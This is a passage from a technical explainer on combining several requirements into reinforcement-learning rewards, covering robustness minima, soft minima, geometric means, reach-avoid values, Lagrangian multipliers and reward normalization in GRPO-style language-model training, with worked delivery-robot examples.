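A weighted sum of distances, with coefficients from a grid search, did about as well as the minimum on this task. On a harder task, with three goals to visit in a fixed order, the minimum did considerably better. A third reward, with fixed points for goals and obstacles, produced no useful policy on the harder task because the agent earned points too rarely. Li and colleagues scored all the agents by robustness, which favours the agents trained on it, but positive robustness guarantees that the agent did the task correctly.

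Li and colleagues also taught a real robot to put bread in a toaster. It had to avoid the table and the toaster, reach the slot, and keep its gripper closed until it got there and open afterwards. The robot succeeded in all 10 trials when trained with the minimum as reward, but never learned when to open the gripper when trained with a hand-tuned weighted sum. Li and colleagues note that a large coefficient on reaching the slot reduces the effort spent on gripper timing, so the robot may have dropped that requirement. Better coefficients might have worked, but an exhaustive search on a physical robot wasn't feasible.

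Graded scores like these require training in which violations can happen. Li and colleagues let the simulated arm pass through obstacles and removed the real toaster, so that the penalty could grow with how deeply the arm intruded.

### Units and masking

Only the lowest robustness value affects the reward. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage, because training concentrates on whatever currently limits the agent. But they warn that if one value changes on a different scale from the rest, the agent may focus entirely on that sub-task. In the toaster task, the gripper's position ran from 0 to 100, so they rescaled it by hand.

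The delivery robot shows how much the units matter. Suppose the depot is 40 metres away and the robot must stay at least 1 metre from people. If it brushes against someone and stops 20 metres short, its safety value is −1 and its depot value is −20, so the reward is the lower value, −20. The safety value can't fall below −1, so it doesn't affect the reward until the robot is within about a metre of the depot. If the designer measures the depot value in kilometres instead, a parked robot scores −0.04. Any drive that comes closer than 0.96 metres to a person scores less than that, which favours staying parked. Dividing each value by its range turns −1 and −20 into −1 and −0.5, whatever the original units.

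Units would not affect whether a perfect planner met the requirements in a fully predictable environment, because every successful plan has a positive score and every failed one a negative score. They matter for an agent that is still failing or whose results vary between episodes. A policy that succeeds with a margin of 10 in half its episodes and fails with a margin of −1 in the other half averages 4.5, while one that always succeeds with a margin of 1 averages only 1. Capping the values at 1 lowers the first policy's average to 0.

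Mehdipour and colleagues discuss two further limitations of using the minimum. One is "masking", where only the worst requirement contributes to the score, and the other is "locality", where the score depends on a single moment. The reward for a 100-step episode therefore reflects one requirement at one step. If a requirement can't be met, its value may stay the lowest throughout training, and the agent then neglects all the others.

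A soft minimum reduces masking:

soft minimum = −(1/β) ln(e^(−βρ₁) + … + e^(−βρₙ))

A larger β brings the soft minimum closer to the true minimum. If two requirements have values of −1 and −0.5, the worse one gets 62 per cent of the gradient weight at β = 1 and 99 per cent at β = 10. For n requirements, the soft minimum is lower than the true one by up to ln(n)/β, so it can be negative even when every requirement holds. For example, two margins of 0.05 give a soft minimum of about −0.02 at β = 10.

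### Products and geometric means

Multiplying the scores also prevents a good result on one requirement from making up for complete failure on another. With each score sᵢ between 0 and 1, the product and the weighted geometric mean are

product = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

geometric mean = s₁^p₁ × s₂^p₂ × … × sₙ^pₙ

where the exponents pᵢ add up to 1. For pass-or-fail scores, both equal the joint reward. For graded scores, changing the unit of one score multiplies the total by the same factor for every policy and leaves the ranking alone, which is not true of a sum or a minimum. The designer still has to decide what counts as zero.

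Raising one score in a product adds the increase times all the other scores, so the gain is tiny when another score is near zero. If the wet-floor score is 0.01, raising the depot score from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.001. The gain is also small when many scores below 1 are multiplied. With ten scores of 0.5, the product is about 0.001, and raising one of them to 0.6 adds 0.0002. The geometric mean of the same scores is 0.5, and the same improvement adds 0.009. But when two scores are exactly 0, improving just one of them adds nothing under either formula. The agent then has no reason to work on either requirement until it happens to improve both at once.

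Rescaling the scores so that the worst possible value is 0.05 keeps some signal, but it also gives a small reward for complete failure. The designer also has to rescale raw robustness values before multiplying them, because two violations of −1 would otherwise multiply to +1.

A small exponent has much the same effect as a small weight. With an exponent of 0.05, halving a requirement's score lowers the overall score by only about 3 per cent, so a slightly better score on another requirement can make up for it.

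### Weighted and averaged robustness

Mehdipour and colleagues give each requirement a share of importance pᵢ, with the shares adding up to 1. Their weighted minimum multiplies a violated requirement's value by pᵢ and a satisfied one's by 1 − pᵢ, then takes the lowest result. Both multiplications make an important requirement more likely to determine the score. For example, if two requirements with shares of 2/3 and 1/3 are both satisfied by 0.25, their values become 0.083 and 0.167, so the more important one determines the score. However, requirements above the lowest still contribute nothing.

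Their averaged version lets every violation count. It has two cases:

all requirements hold: ρ₁^p₁ × … × ρₙ^pₙ

at least one fails: p₁ min(ρ₁, 0) + … + pₙ min(ρₙ, 0)

The score is still positive only if all requirements hold. When one fails, satisfied requirements count as 0, so their margins can't offset the failure. With equal shares, values of −1 and −0.5 give −0.75, and improving either one raises the score.

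This version also ranks the car's two paths. Each path breaks its rule at 2 of 8 time points, which gives a value of −0.25. If avoiding the blocked area has a share of 1/2 and staying in the lane has 1/4, crossing the blocked area scores −0.125 and leaving the lane scores −0.0625, so the car leaves its lane. A joint reward would give both paths 0.

Averaging over time is risky for safety requirements, though. One step of full violation in a 1,000-step episode contributes −0.001 to the average, while the minimum over time would be −1. The definition by Mehdipour and colleagues allows a different formula for each logical operator, so a designer can take the minimum over time for each safety requirement and average only across requirements.

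Averaging across requirements also brings back trade-offs between violations. Suppose every requirement has a margin of 1 when met and −1 when violated, and the fire door is open with probability q. With equal shares, the door route averages 2q − 1 and the lift route −0.5, so the door route scores higher only if the door is open in more than 25 per cent of episodes, even though the lift route never meets both requirements. With the plain minimum, the lift route averages −1, and the door route scores higher for any q above 0.

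Mehdipour and colleagues used their formulas to plan paths for a system with known dynamics. In the main test, the planned path visited whichever of two regions had the higher priority. This is evidence that the shares work as intended in planning, but not that an agent learns well from these scores by trial and error.

### Reach-avoid learning

The formulas so far score a whole episode. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* instead changes how the agent calculates the value of a state. Let g(s) be the safety margin in state s, and l(s) the goal margin, which is positive inside the target region. With the paper's signs reversed so that positive is good, the value of a state is

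V(s) = min{g(s), max[l(s), best V(s′)]}

where s′ is the next state and "best" refers to the choice of action. A positive value means that the agent can reach the target without a violation on the way. For the delivery robot, the calculation could look like this:

| State | Safety margin g | Goal margin l | Best next value | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dry corridor, leading to the depot | 2 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
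| Puddle, leading to the depot | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Start, leading to corridor or puddle | 2 | −5 | 1 | 1 |

The puddle has a negative value although it leads straight to the depot. If someone blocks the corridor, the best next value at the start falls to −1, and so does the start's own value. Raising the goal reward by any amount does not change this.

The reach-avoid value requires one course of action that both reaches the target and stays safe. Solving the two requirements separately would not be enough, because from some states the agent can meet either one but not both together.

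For learning, the paper adds a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{l(s), g(s)} + γ min{g(s), max[l(s), best V(s′)]}

Discounting by γ amounts to assuming that the episode ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. Discounting can make a weighted sum favour the wrong policy, but here it only makes the values more conservative. The paper proves that the agent can succeed from every state with a positive discounted value. Under mild conditions, the set of these states approaches the full set of states from which the agent can succeed as γ approaches 1.

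The paper's comparison with summed costs, mentioned in the first section, used a simulated point that moved steadily upwards and could steer only sideways. With a collision penalty of 0.1, the summed version learned much more slowly than the reach-avoid version. Even with a penalty of 1, its final success rate was lower, and its paths often passed close to obstacles. The results are averages over 50 training runs, each tested from 1,281 starting positions.

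They then built a course with two thin obstacles. The summed version found correct paths only near the target. Ending the episode at a collision helped at the sides of the course, but the agent still hit the obstacles when it started below them. The reach-avoid version found correct paths almost everywhere.

The two agents in the comparison differed in more than how they combined requirements. The reach-avoid agent received graded distances, while the summed-reward agent received only fixed costs at the target and the obstacles. The reach-avoid agent also used a discount factor of 0.9999, compared with 0.95 for the summed-reward agent. At 0.95, a cost 50 steps away counts for only 8 per cent of its value. A sum with graded terms and a higher discount factor might have done better.

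Reach-avoid learning can still fail to enforce a requirement. The formula covers safety only until the robot arrives, so it may reach the depot and then roll into a puddle. If the robot must stay safe after arriving, the target should include only states where it can. The formula also assumes that each action has one predictable outcome, which isn't true in a corridor full of people.

The guarantee holds for exact values, but neural networks only approximate them. The paper reports how often the learned value predicted success but the policy failed. This false-success rate was 6.6 and 7.9 per cent for two simulated cars, 20 per cent for a lunar lander and 23.3 per cent for a pursuit game. The paper therefore recommends simulating the policy from the current state before trusting it. With an accurate simulator, this removes false successes.

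Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, use no reward. They train a network on recorded random runs to predict the next action, given a goal and a list of regions to avoid. They treat the last state of each run as its goal. Each run appears twice in the training data, once with regions that it avoided and a label for success, and once with regions that it entered and a label for failure. The trained network always receives the success label when it is used.

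Every run labelled as a success both reaches its goal and avoids its forbidden regions, so the network learns from examples that meet both requirements at once. In one test with region settings absent from training, the network's normalized cost for entering forbidden regions was 35.7 per cent lower than that of the best alternative, which had been retrained for those settings. Li and Zitnik object that methods with safety constraints give avoidance priority, which doesn't suit tasks where the agent can't avoid a region. Their own method has no weight or rule that lets the designer choose which requirement to relax when the two conflict.

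### Temporal-logic rewards in 2026

Minimum-robustness rewards arrive only at the end of an episode, and checking a formula with deadlines usually requires a record of earlier states. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) avoids both problems with a tube, a region that moves and changes shape over time. The designer builds the tube so that any path that stays inside it satisfies the whole formula. The agent then needs to know only its current state and the time.

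If the tube is a ball with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward at each step is

k × [r(t) − distance from x to c(t)]

where x is the agent's state and k a positive constant. This is positive inside the tube and negative outside. If the tube is a box, the reward is instead a sum over the dimensions of the state:

k₁ × (margin in dimension 1) + … + kₙ × (margin in dimension n)

Here the margin is the distance to the nearer wall, and it is negative outside the walls. Both forms give feedback at every step, which solves the sparsity problem, and neither depends only on the worst value.

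However, the box reward brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. If the robot is 2 metres inside the box in one direction and 1 metre outside it in another, equal constants give a reward of +1. Only the ball reward penalizes every departure from the tube, although Jagabathula and colleagues state that both rewards do. Replacing the sum in the box reward with the lowest margin would fix this.

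Even with the ball, the agent adds up its rewards over time, so many steps near the centre can make up for a short departure. This is a problem when the robot turns too slowly to follow the centre throughout, since otherwise no path earns more than following it. The method also needs a valid tube, and none exists when the requirements conflict. The 2025 monitoring method by Adalat and Belardinelli also gives feedback during the episode but still relies on hand-set weights.

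### Which form to use

| Situation | Form to try first |
|---|---|
| Some policy meets all requirements in nearly every episode | Sum of pass-or-fail terms with equal weights |
| Training already produces some joint successes | Joint reward plus small separate terms |
| Joint success is very rare, but near misses are measurable | Soft minimum of robustness values, divided by their ranges and capped |
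| Units are arbitrary and scores stay well above zero | Geometric mean |
| The requirements can't all hold | Averaged robustness, with the minimum over time for safety |
| One target, known forbidden regions, predictable outcomes | Reach-avoid value |
| Deadlines, and a tube that the robot can follow | Tube reward, with a ball or the lowest margin of a box |

A policy that earns a higher graded reward than another can still be less likely to meet every requirement. A designer who wants all the requirements met together should therefore choose between trained policies by the share of test episodes in which each policy met all of them.

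## Letting training adjust the weights

Each added requirement multiplies the number of weight settings a designer has to try. Roy and colleagues measured this effect in a simulated arena where an agent had to reach a goal while meeting up to three behavioural requirements: look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, stay off lava 99 per cent of the time, and have energy left 99 per cent of the time. They tried seven values for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and ran training separately for every combination.

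| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The two successful pairs were a marker penalty of 0.1 with a lava penalty of 2, and a marker penalty of 0.25 with a lava penalty of 1. A finer grid or a second seed might have revealed a good setting for three requirements, but few designers can do more than 343 runs. With five requirements, the same grid would take 16,807 runs.

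### A limit and a multiplier

Instead of choosing a weight, the designer can state how often the agent may violate each requirement and let training find the weight. The requirement is then called a constraint. The standard method combines the main reward and the constraints in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ₁(c₁(π) − d₁) − … − λₙ(cₙ(π) − dₙ)

Here J(π) is the expected return of policy π on the main reward, cᵢ(π) is its violation rate on requirement i, dᵢ is the limit, and λᵢ is the multiplier, which can't be negative. The agent changes its policy to raise L. After each round of training, the multipliers change to lower it:

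λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η(cᵢ(π) − dᵢ))

A multiplier rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls while the agent stays within it. The step size η sets how fast the multipliers change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a "learned price of constraint violation". Between updates the multipliers are constant, so the agent's reward is an ordinary weighted sum.

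Suppose the delivery robot's depot and wet-floor terms each have a weight of 1, distance violations are limited to 2 per cent of episodes, and η is 10. Suppose also that the robot finds the best policy for the current multiplier before each update and that the violation rates are exact. The long route at normal speed (B) violates the distance requirement in 4 per cent of episodes, so each update under B adds 10 × (0.04 − 0.02) = 0.2 to the multiplier. The same route driven slowly (C) violates it in 1 per cent, so each update under C subtracts 0.1.

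| Update | Multiplier | Best policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | B | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | B | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | B | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | B | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | C | −0.1 |
| 6 | 0.7 | C | −0.1 |
| 7 | 0.6 | B | +0.2 |
| 8 | 0.8 | C | −0.1 |

From the fifth update on, the multiplier cycles through 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, on either side of the break-even weight of 0.67. The robot uses C twice as often as B, so its violation rate averages (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2 per cent, which is the limit. With the original weights of 10 and 5 on the other terms, the multiplier would take 34 updates to climb past 6.67.

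The average matches the limit because the multiplier is η times the running total of excess violations. If that total neither grows nor shrinks over time, the excess must average zero. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) likewise shows that if the multiplier for an agent's spending budget settles above zero and below any cap, the agent overspends exactly as often as the designer allows.

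A multiplier that stays at zero indicates that the requirement is already met. With a limit of 5 per cent, B already complies, so the multiplier stays at zero and the distance term has no effect for as long as B stays within the limit. If the corridor fills up during training and violations pass 5 per cent, the multiplier starts to rise, whereas a fixed weight would stay the same.

### Oscillation and randomised policies

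Reducing the step size to 1 narrows the multiplier's swing to between 0.66 and 0.68, but the robot still alternates between B and C, and the initial climb takes 34 updates instead of 4. The alternation continues because none of the robot's individual policies has a violation rate of exactly 2 per cent. At a weight of exactly 2/3, B and C score the same, so the weight does not determine how often to use each, as in the earlier example of a tolerated risk. The best way to use the 2 per cent allowance is to pick C with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3 before each episode. This randomised policy delivers 91.7 per cent of the parcels, compared with 91 per cent for C alone.

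*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which weights fail more completely. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the task. Suppose each step at the base earns a reward of 1 and each step in a region earns that region's multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both are 1, every policy earns the same reward, so even the correct weights don't lead the agent to the correct policy.

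Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that an agent can still meet every limit on average over time if it keeps updating the multipliers and follows the best policy for each setting. The proof assumes, among other things, that some policy meets all the limits with a margin. The result applies to the sequence of policies as a whole, so the designer can't stop training at an arbitrary update and expect the agent to meet the limits. If the delivery robot's training stops when the multiplier is 0.6, the designer gets B, which violates the requirement twice as often as allowed.

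One solution is to save many versions of the policy and pick one at random for each episode, but storing them all is impractical for large networks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train one policy that takes the multipliers as an input, and they keep updating the multipliers while the agent is in use. In a test with four regions that required 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the agent's time, all 100 runs met all four requirements. For the delivery robot, the simplest solution is to keep C, which complies by itself and reduces deliveries by only 0.7 percentage points.

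Oscillations in real training are usually larger than in the table, because an agent needs time to respond. If the robot took five more updates to learn to drive slowly, the multiplier would reach 1.8 and then need 12 updates to fall below the break-even weight again. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the usual method, which improves the policy only a little between updates, the policy switched about 8,000 rollouts after the multiplier passed the critical value. Random error in C's measured violation rate adds to the problem. With 100 episodes per update, it would typically change the multiplier by 0.1, as much as the intended change.

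Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated the oscillation as a control problem. The usual multiplier responds only to accumulated violations, so they added terms for the current violation and for how fast it is changing. They reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. However, *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this method and an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. More elaborate controllers have followed, including one in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) that estimates and compensates for disturbances but has so far run only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognized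 problem, even with a single multiplier.

A limit on an average also allows some very bad episodes. In one of the *Saute RL* comparisons, a simulated car trained with the method of Stooke and colleagues had an average safety cost of 13.7 during training, but its 99th percentile was 83. Without any safety method, the average was higher (19.9) but the 99th percentile was lower (68). With *Saute RL*, which adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes, the 99th percentile was 0.

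Separate limits don't ensure that the agent meets all the requirements in the same episode either, as the lift route example showed. A designer who wants that has to limit the share of episodes in which at least one requirement fails.

### Limits that cannot all be met

Now suppose the designer allows the robot to miss the depot in 5 per cent of episodes and to violate the distance requirement in 1 per cent. No policy or mixture of policies achieves both. With a step size of 10, each update changes the two multipliers as follows:

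| Policy | Depot multiplier | Distance multiplier | Depot + twice distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short route | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| B: long route | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| C: long route, driven slowly | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| D: standing still | +9.5 | −0.1 | +9.3 |

The last column is positive for every policy, so this combination of the multipliers grows without bound whatever the robot does.

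Roy and colleagues produced the same effect by requiring an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. After 7.5 million steps they replaced this with a requirement the agent could meet. By then, the multiplier had grown so large that the critic's errors diverged and performance collapsed. Their remedy is to normalize the multipliers so that they and the weight of the main reward always add up to 1:

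λₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Training now adjusts the base values zₖ, and a₀ stands for the main reward. With this change, the multipliers and the critic's errors stayed bounded.

Normalization limits the size of the updates but not the ratios between the weights. With five constraints and all base values at 0, the main reward has a weight of 0.17. If one base value rises to 5, that weight falls below 0.01. A constraint that cannot be satisfied can therefore still take nearly all the weight, even though training stays numerically stable.

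Another common remedy is to cap the multiplier, but then the designer has to choose the cap. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries eight fixed multipliers between 0.3 and 1,000 and sets the cap at the largest one before the agent's return falls to 75 per cent or less of what it gets without a penalty. The caps ranged from 1 to 30 across five tasks. When the limit can't be met, the capped multiplier acts as a large fixed weight. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this for a building's heating control, where no controller could keep the temperature within bounds at every step. The learned controllers with a constraint and a cap of 100 used about 30 per cent more energy than those with the largest ordinary comfort weight.

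A multiplier may keep rising because the limit is impossible to meet, but also because the agent hasn't discovered the compliant behaviour or because the predicted cost is zero, as in the earlier example of learning inside an inaccurate model. Training the agent on the constraints alone helps to tell these cases apart. If it then meets them all, the constraints are compatible with each other, and any remaining conflict is with the goal.

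### A goal starved by its constraints

Standing still meets any limit on the robot's safety violations, so a limit that is too strict can make the robot stop delivering. Suppose the designer tightens the distance limit to 0.5 per cent. The robot soon switches to slow driving (C), but its violation rate is still 1 per cent, so the multiplier keeps growing by 0.05 per update. The behaviour doesn't change for about 1,800 updates, so a designer who watches only the satisfaction rates gets no warning before the multiplier passes 90 and the robot parks. From then on, the robot alternates between C and parking and delivers only 45.5 per cent of the parcels.

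When Roy and colleagues imposed five constraints at once, the agent learned to satisfy them but failed to reach its goal, although it could solve the task under any one of them alone. With normalized multipliers, the main reward gets little weight while any constraint is violated. Once the agent has settled into a trivial behaviour that satisfies the constraints, it can hardly leave it without violating one.

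They therefore turned the goal itself into a constraint: the agent had to reach its destination in 99 per cent of episodes. This success constraint has its own multiplier, which grows while the agent fails. But a pass-or-fail signal is hard to learn from if the agent rarely succeeds, so they also let the main reward, which pays for progress towards the goal, borrow that multiplier. The weight of the main reward becomes

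max(λ₀, λ for the success constraint)

where λ₀ is its ordinary normalized weight. They call this a bootstrap constraint.

| Training with five behavioural requirements | Result after 10 million steps |
|---|---|
| Main reward only | Learns the task quickly, meets none of the requirements |
| Multipliers | Meets the requirements, fails the task |
| Multipliers and success constraint | Meets the requirements and does the task |
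| Multipliers and bootstrap constraint | The same, but learns the task much faster |

These results are averages over five seeds. The failed search over three weights used about a billion steps in total, but each run lasted only 3 million, and some may have needed longer. An agent with four constraints and the bootstrap also succeeded in a larger game world with buildings and uneven ground, after up to 50 million steps.

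The success constraint can't resolve a real conflict between requirements. If the delivery robot can't both reach the depot in 90 per cent of episodes and keep distance violations to 0.5 per cent, both multipliers will keep rising, which reveals the conflict. Roy and colleagues also point out that the success threshold sets a priority. A high threshold favours the goal, while a low one mainly helps the agent escape the trivial behaviour.

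### Weights driven by distance from a target

Some methods adjust weights towards a target without using a Lagrangian. *JudgePanel* trains a language model to compare answers and gives it separate rewards for a correct verdict, good discussion, efficiency and format. For each reward it calculates the gap δ, which is the target minus the current average score, and then updates the weight w:

proposed weight = w × (1 + αδ)

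new weight = βw + (1 − β) × proposed weight

The factor α is larger when the score is below the target than when it is above, so weights rise faster than they fall. Before the second step, the method restricts the proposed weight to a fixed range. The constant β, between 0 and 1, smooths the changes.

This asymmetry affects how often the trained agent violates the requirement. Suppose the delivery robot has a distance target of 98 per cent, with α equal to 10 below the target and 5 above it, β = 0.5, and the other weights fixed at 1. Each update under B multiplies the distance weight by 1.1, and each update under C multiplies it by 0.975. Undoing one update under B therefore takes almost four under C, and violations average about 1.6 per cent instead of 2. Restricting the weight's range prevents a runaway weight, but if the maximum is below 0.67, the robot never drives slowly.

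*JudgePanel* compares adaptive with fixed weights using two training algorithms on two benchmarks. Adaptive weights raised accuracy in all four comparisons, by 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points. The paper gives one figure for each setting, so some of the gain may be noise.

Format scores in *JudgePanel* levelled off after about 50 steps, while the other scores were still improving. In *SAW*'s equal-weight training run, correctness levelled off first and format kept changing. Since the order varies, a rule that adjusts the weights based on measured scores is safer than a fixed schedule designed for a model that learns format first.

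Weights that training adjusts to meet a target still need an upper bound. *What to Edit Next* (2026) trains a model to suggest further edits to a user's image and raises the weight on diversity when too many sets of suggestions are alike. It caps this weight because setting it too high can make the model invent unrelated objects just to make its suggestions differ.

*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) describes a simpler rule for walking robots. When violations exceed a tolerance, the robot trains only on the constraint penalties. Otherwise, it trains on the main reward. The rule removes much of the tuning, but some violations persist.

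### Constrained training of driving and language models

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, apply normalized multipliers to models that learn by comparing groups of sampled answers. They put all terms on a common scale before applying the multipliers. In their main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model plans a car's path from images and text. They set a limit of 1 per cent each on collisions the car causes, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. The table shows results on real test scenes. The overall score also includes progress, comfort and other measures, and is zero for any scene with a serious violation.

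| Training | No collision | Drivable area | Direction | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.978 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal weights | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.900 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Hand-tuned weights | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.971 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Overall score as reward | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.947 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Multipliers | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.989 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

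Both sets of fixed weights improved progress at the expense of safety, even though the hand-tuned set gave 80 per cent of the weight to the drivable area. Multipliers improved safety at the expense of progress, but none of the three satisfaction rates reached the intended 0.99. On synthetic scenes where the car had to correct its course, the drivable-area rate was only 0.830. Meeting a limit in training doesn't guarantee meeting it on harder scenes. An older algorithm with multipliers and a critic did slightly better overall on the synthetic scenes (0.536 against 0.516) and worse on the real ones (0.737).

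In a second experiment, Girgis and colleagues had language models solve school mathematics problems. They made short answers the main goal and treated correctness, format and whole-number answers as constraints. Their 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7 per cent of the problems right, using an average of 257 tokens (word fragments) per answer. GDPO, a method with fixed weights, produced answers half as long, but only 76.8 per cent were correct. The correctness constraint kept the model from giving up too much accuracy for brevity.

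Training for harmlessness often has the same form. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximizes helpfulness while a multiplier enforces a limit on expected harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that this gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet the limit. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the 2025 method replaces the limit on expected harm with a high-confidence safety guarantee.

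*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises the problem of choosing when to stop training. The usual guarantee covers an average over many policies, and averaging the parameters of a large model does not produce the corresponding policy. The paper uses a fixed penalty that applies only when expected harm exceeds the limit. This removes the multiplier's oscillation, but the designer must again set a weight, and the limit still applies to average harm rather than to each answer. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps one multiplier per constraint and changes the updates so that the final policy itself converges.

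For some requirements, the designer wants to limit only the average. *LACONIC* (2026) limits the average length of a model's answers rather than the length of each one, so that the model can use more tokens on an olympiad problem than on simple arithmetic.

### Whether limits are easier to choose than weights

A limit usually has a clearer meaning than a weight. "At most 2 per cent of episodes" means the same whether the depot weight is 1 or 10, but the weight needed to achieve it grows tenfold if the designer multiplies all the other terms by ten. Roy and colleagues note that earlier researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to find a realistic range of costs. Limits on rates avoid this step because a rate always lies between 0 and 1.

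Roy and colleagues measure the rate as a share of time steps, so a 1 per cent limit on touching lava allows two steps on lava in every 200-step episode. If a single violation breaks a requirement, the designer should instead measure the share of episodes with a violation.

Limits on other quantities can take as much searching as weights. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needed an extensive search to find limits that made simulated muscle-driven bodies move like humans. The paper notes that these limits at least have a physical meaning, such as a maximum torque on a joint. A learned harm score has no such meaning. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), a looser limit made the model more helpful but less harmless, and the researchers were in effect choosing a weight when they settled on 1.495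 because it gave a good trade-off.

A limit also hides what it costs. The delivery robot's best mixtures of policies show how much this can vary:

| Limit on distance violations | Parcels delivered | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 93% | 0 |
| 2% | 91.7% | 0.67 |
| 1% | 91% | anywhere from 0.67 to 90 |
| 0.5% | 45.5% | 90 |

Halving the limit from 2 to 1 per cent lowers the delivery rate by 0.7 percentage points, but halving it again lowers the rate by 45.5. The multiplier measures this trade-off. When it is 0.67, reducing distance violations by one percentage point lowers the other terms by 0.67 points, and when it is 90, the same reduction lowers them by 90. Once the robot is within its limit, it has no incentive to reduce violations further, even when doing so would barely affect the other terms. With a 2 per cent limit, it has twice as many violations as C in exchange for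 those 0.7 points. A designer can start with the highest acceptable violation rate, check the multiplier, and keep tightening the limit while the multiplier stays low.

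## Several rewards in language-model training

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, often using a sum of several rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes two common sources of reward. One is a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people would prefer. The other is an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is right or a program passes its tests. Developers can combine these scores with terms for format, length or safety. The training algorithm then rescales the scores, which can make a requirement count for much more or less than its weight suggests.

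### How GRPO compares answers

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of the group comparison described earlier. It also divides by the group's spread, so an answer j with a total reward of Rⱼ has the advantage

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes every word of the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The group mean replaces the critic, so the developer doesn't have to train one.

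Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained models to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Suppose four answers to one request receive these scores, and both rewards have a weight of 1:

| Answer | Correctness | Format | Total | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.15 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.15 |
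| 4 | −3 | 1 | −2 | −0.82 |

The totals have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 3.04. Getting the call right raises the advantage by 1.97 and getting the format right raises it by 0.33, so correctness counts six times as much. Answer 4 has the right format but a strongly negative advantage, so training makes its format less likely along with its content. (The standard deviations here divide by the number of answers. Liu and colleagues divide by one less, which shrinks all the advantages in a group by the same factor.)

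Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AeSlides*, derive the general rule. When the algorithm adds the rewards first and normalizes afterwards, each reward has an effective weight of

standard deviation of that reward ÷ standard deviation of the total

In the example, the effective weight is 0.99 for correctness and 0.16 for format. Pan and colleagues also simulated four rewards in groups of eight answers and found that one reward already dominated the advantage when its standard deviation was about three times that of each of the others. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the formula gives that reward an effective weight of 0.87 and each of the others 0.29.

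A six-to-one ratio is fine if the developer wants correctness to matter six times as much, but not if they chose the ranges −3 to 3 and 0 to 1 only because they were convenient for scoring.

Joarder and colleagues, who found the 10-to-20-fold imbalance mentioned earlier, trained models without giving them correct answers. One reward measured how many of the sampled answers to a problem agreed, and the other measured how confident the model was in its own words. Both had the same weight, but the confidence reward varied more. At each training step, the researchers calculated how strongly each reward changed the probabilities of the model's words. When they added the rewards before normalizing, the agreement reward had very little effect. After 280 steps, the model trained this way solved 46.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 67.2 per cent when they normalized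 the rewards separately.

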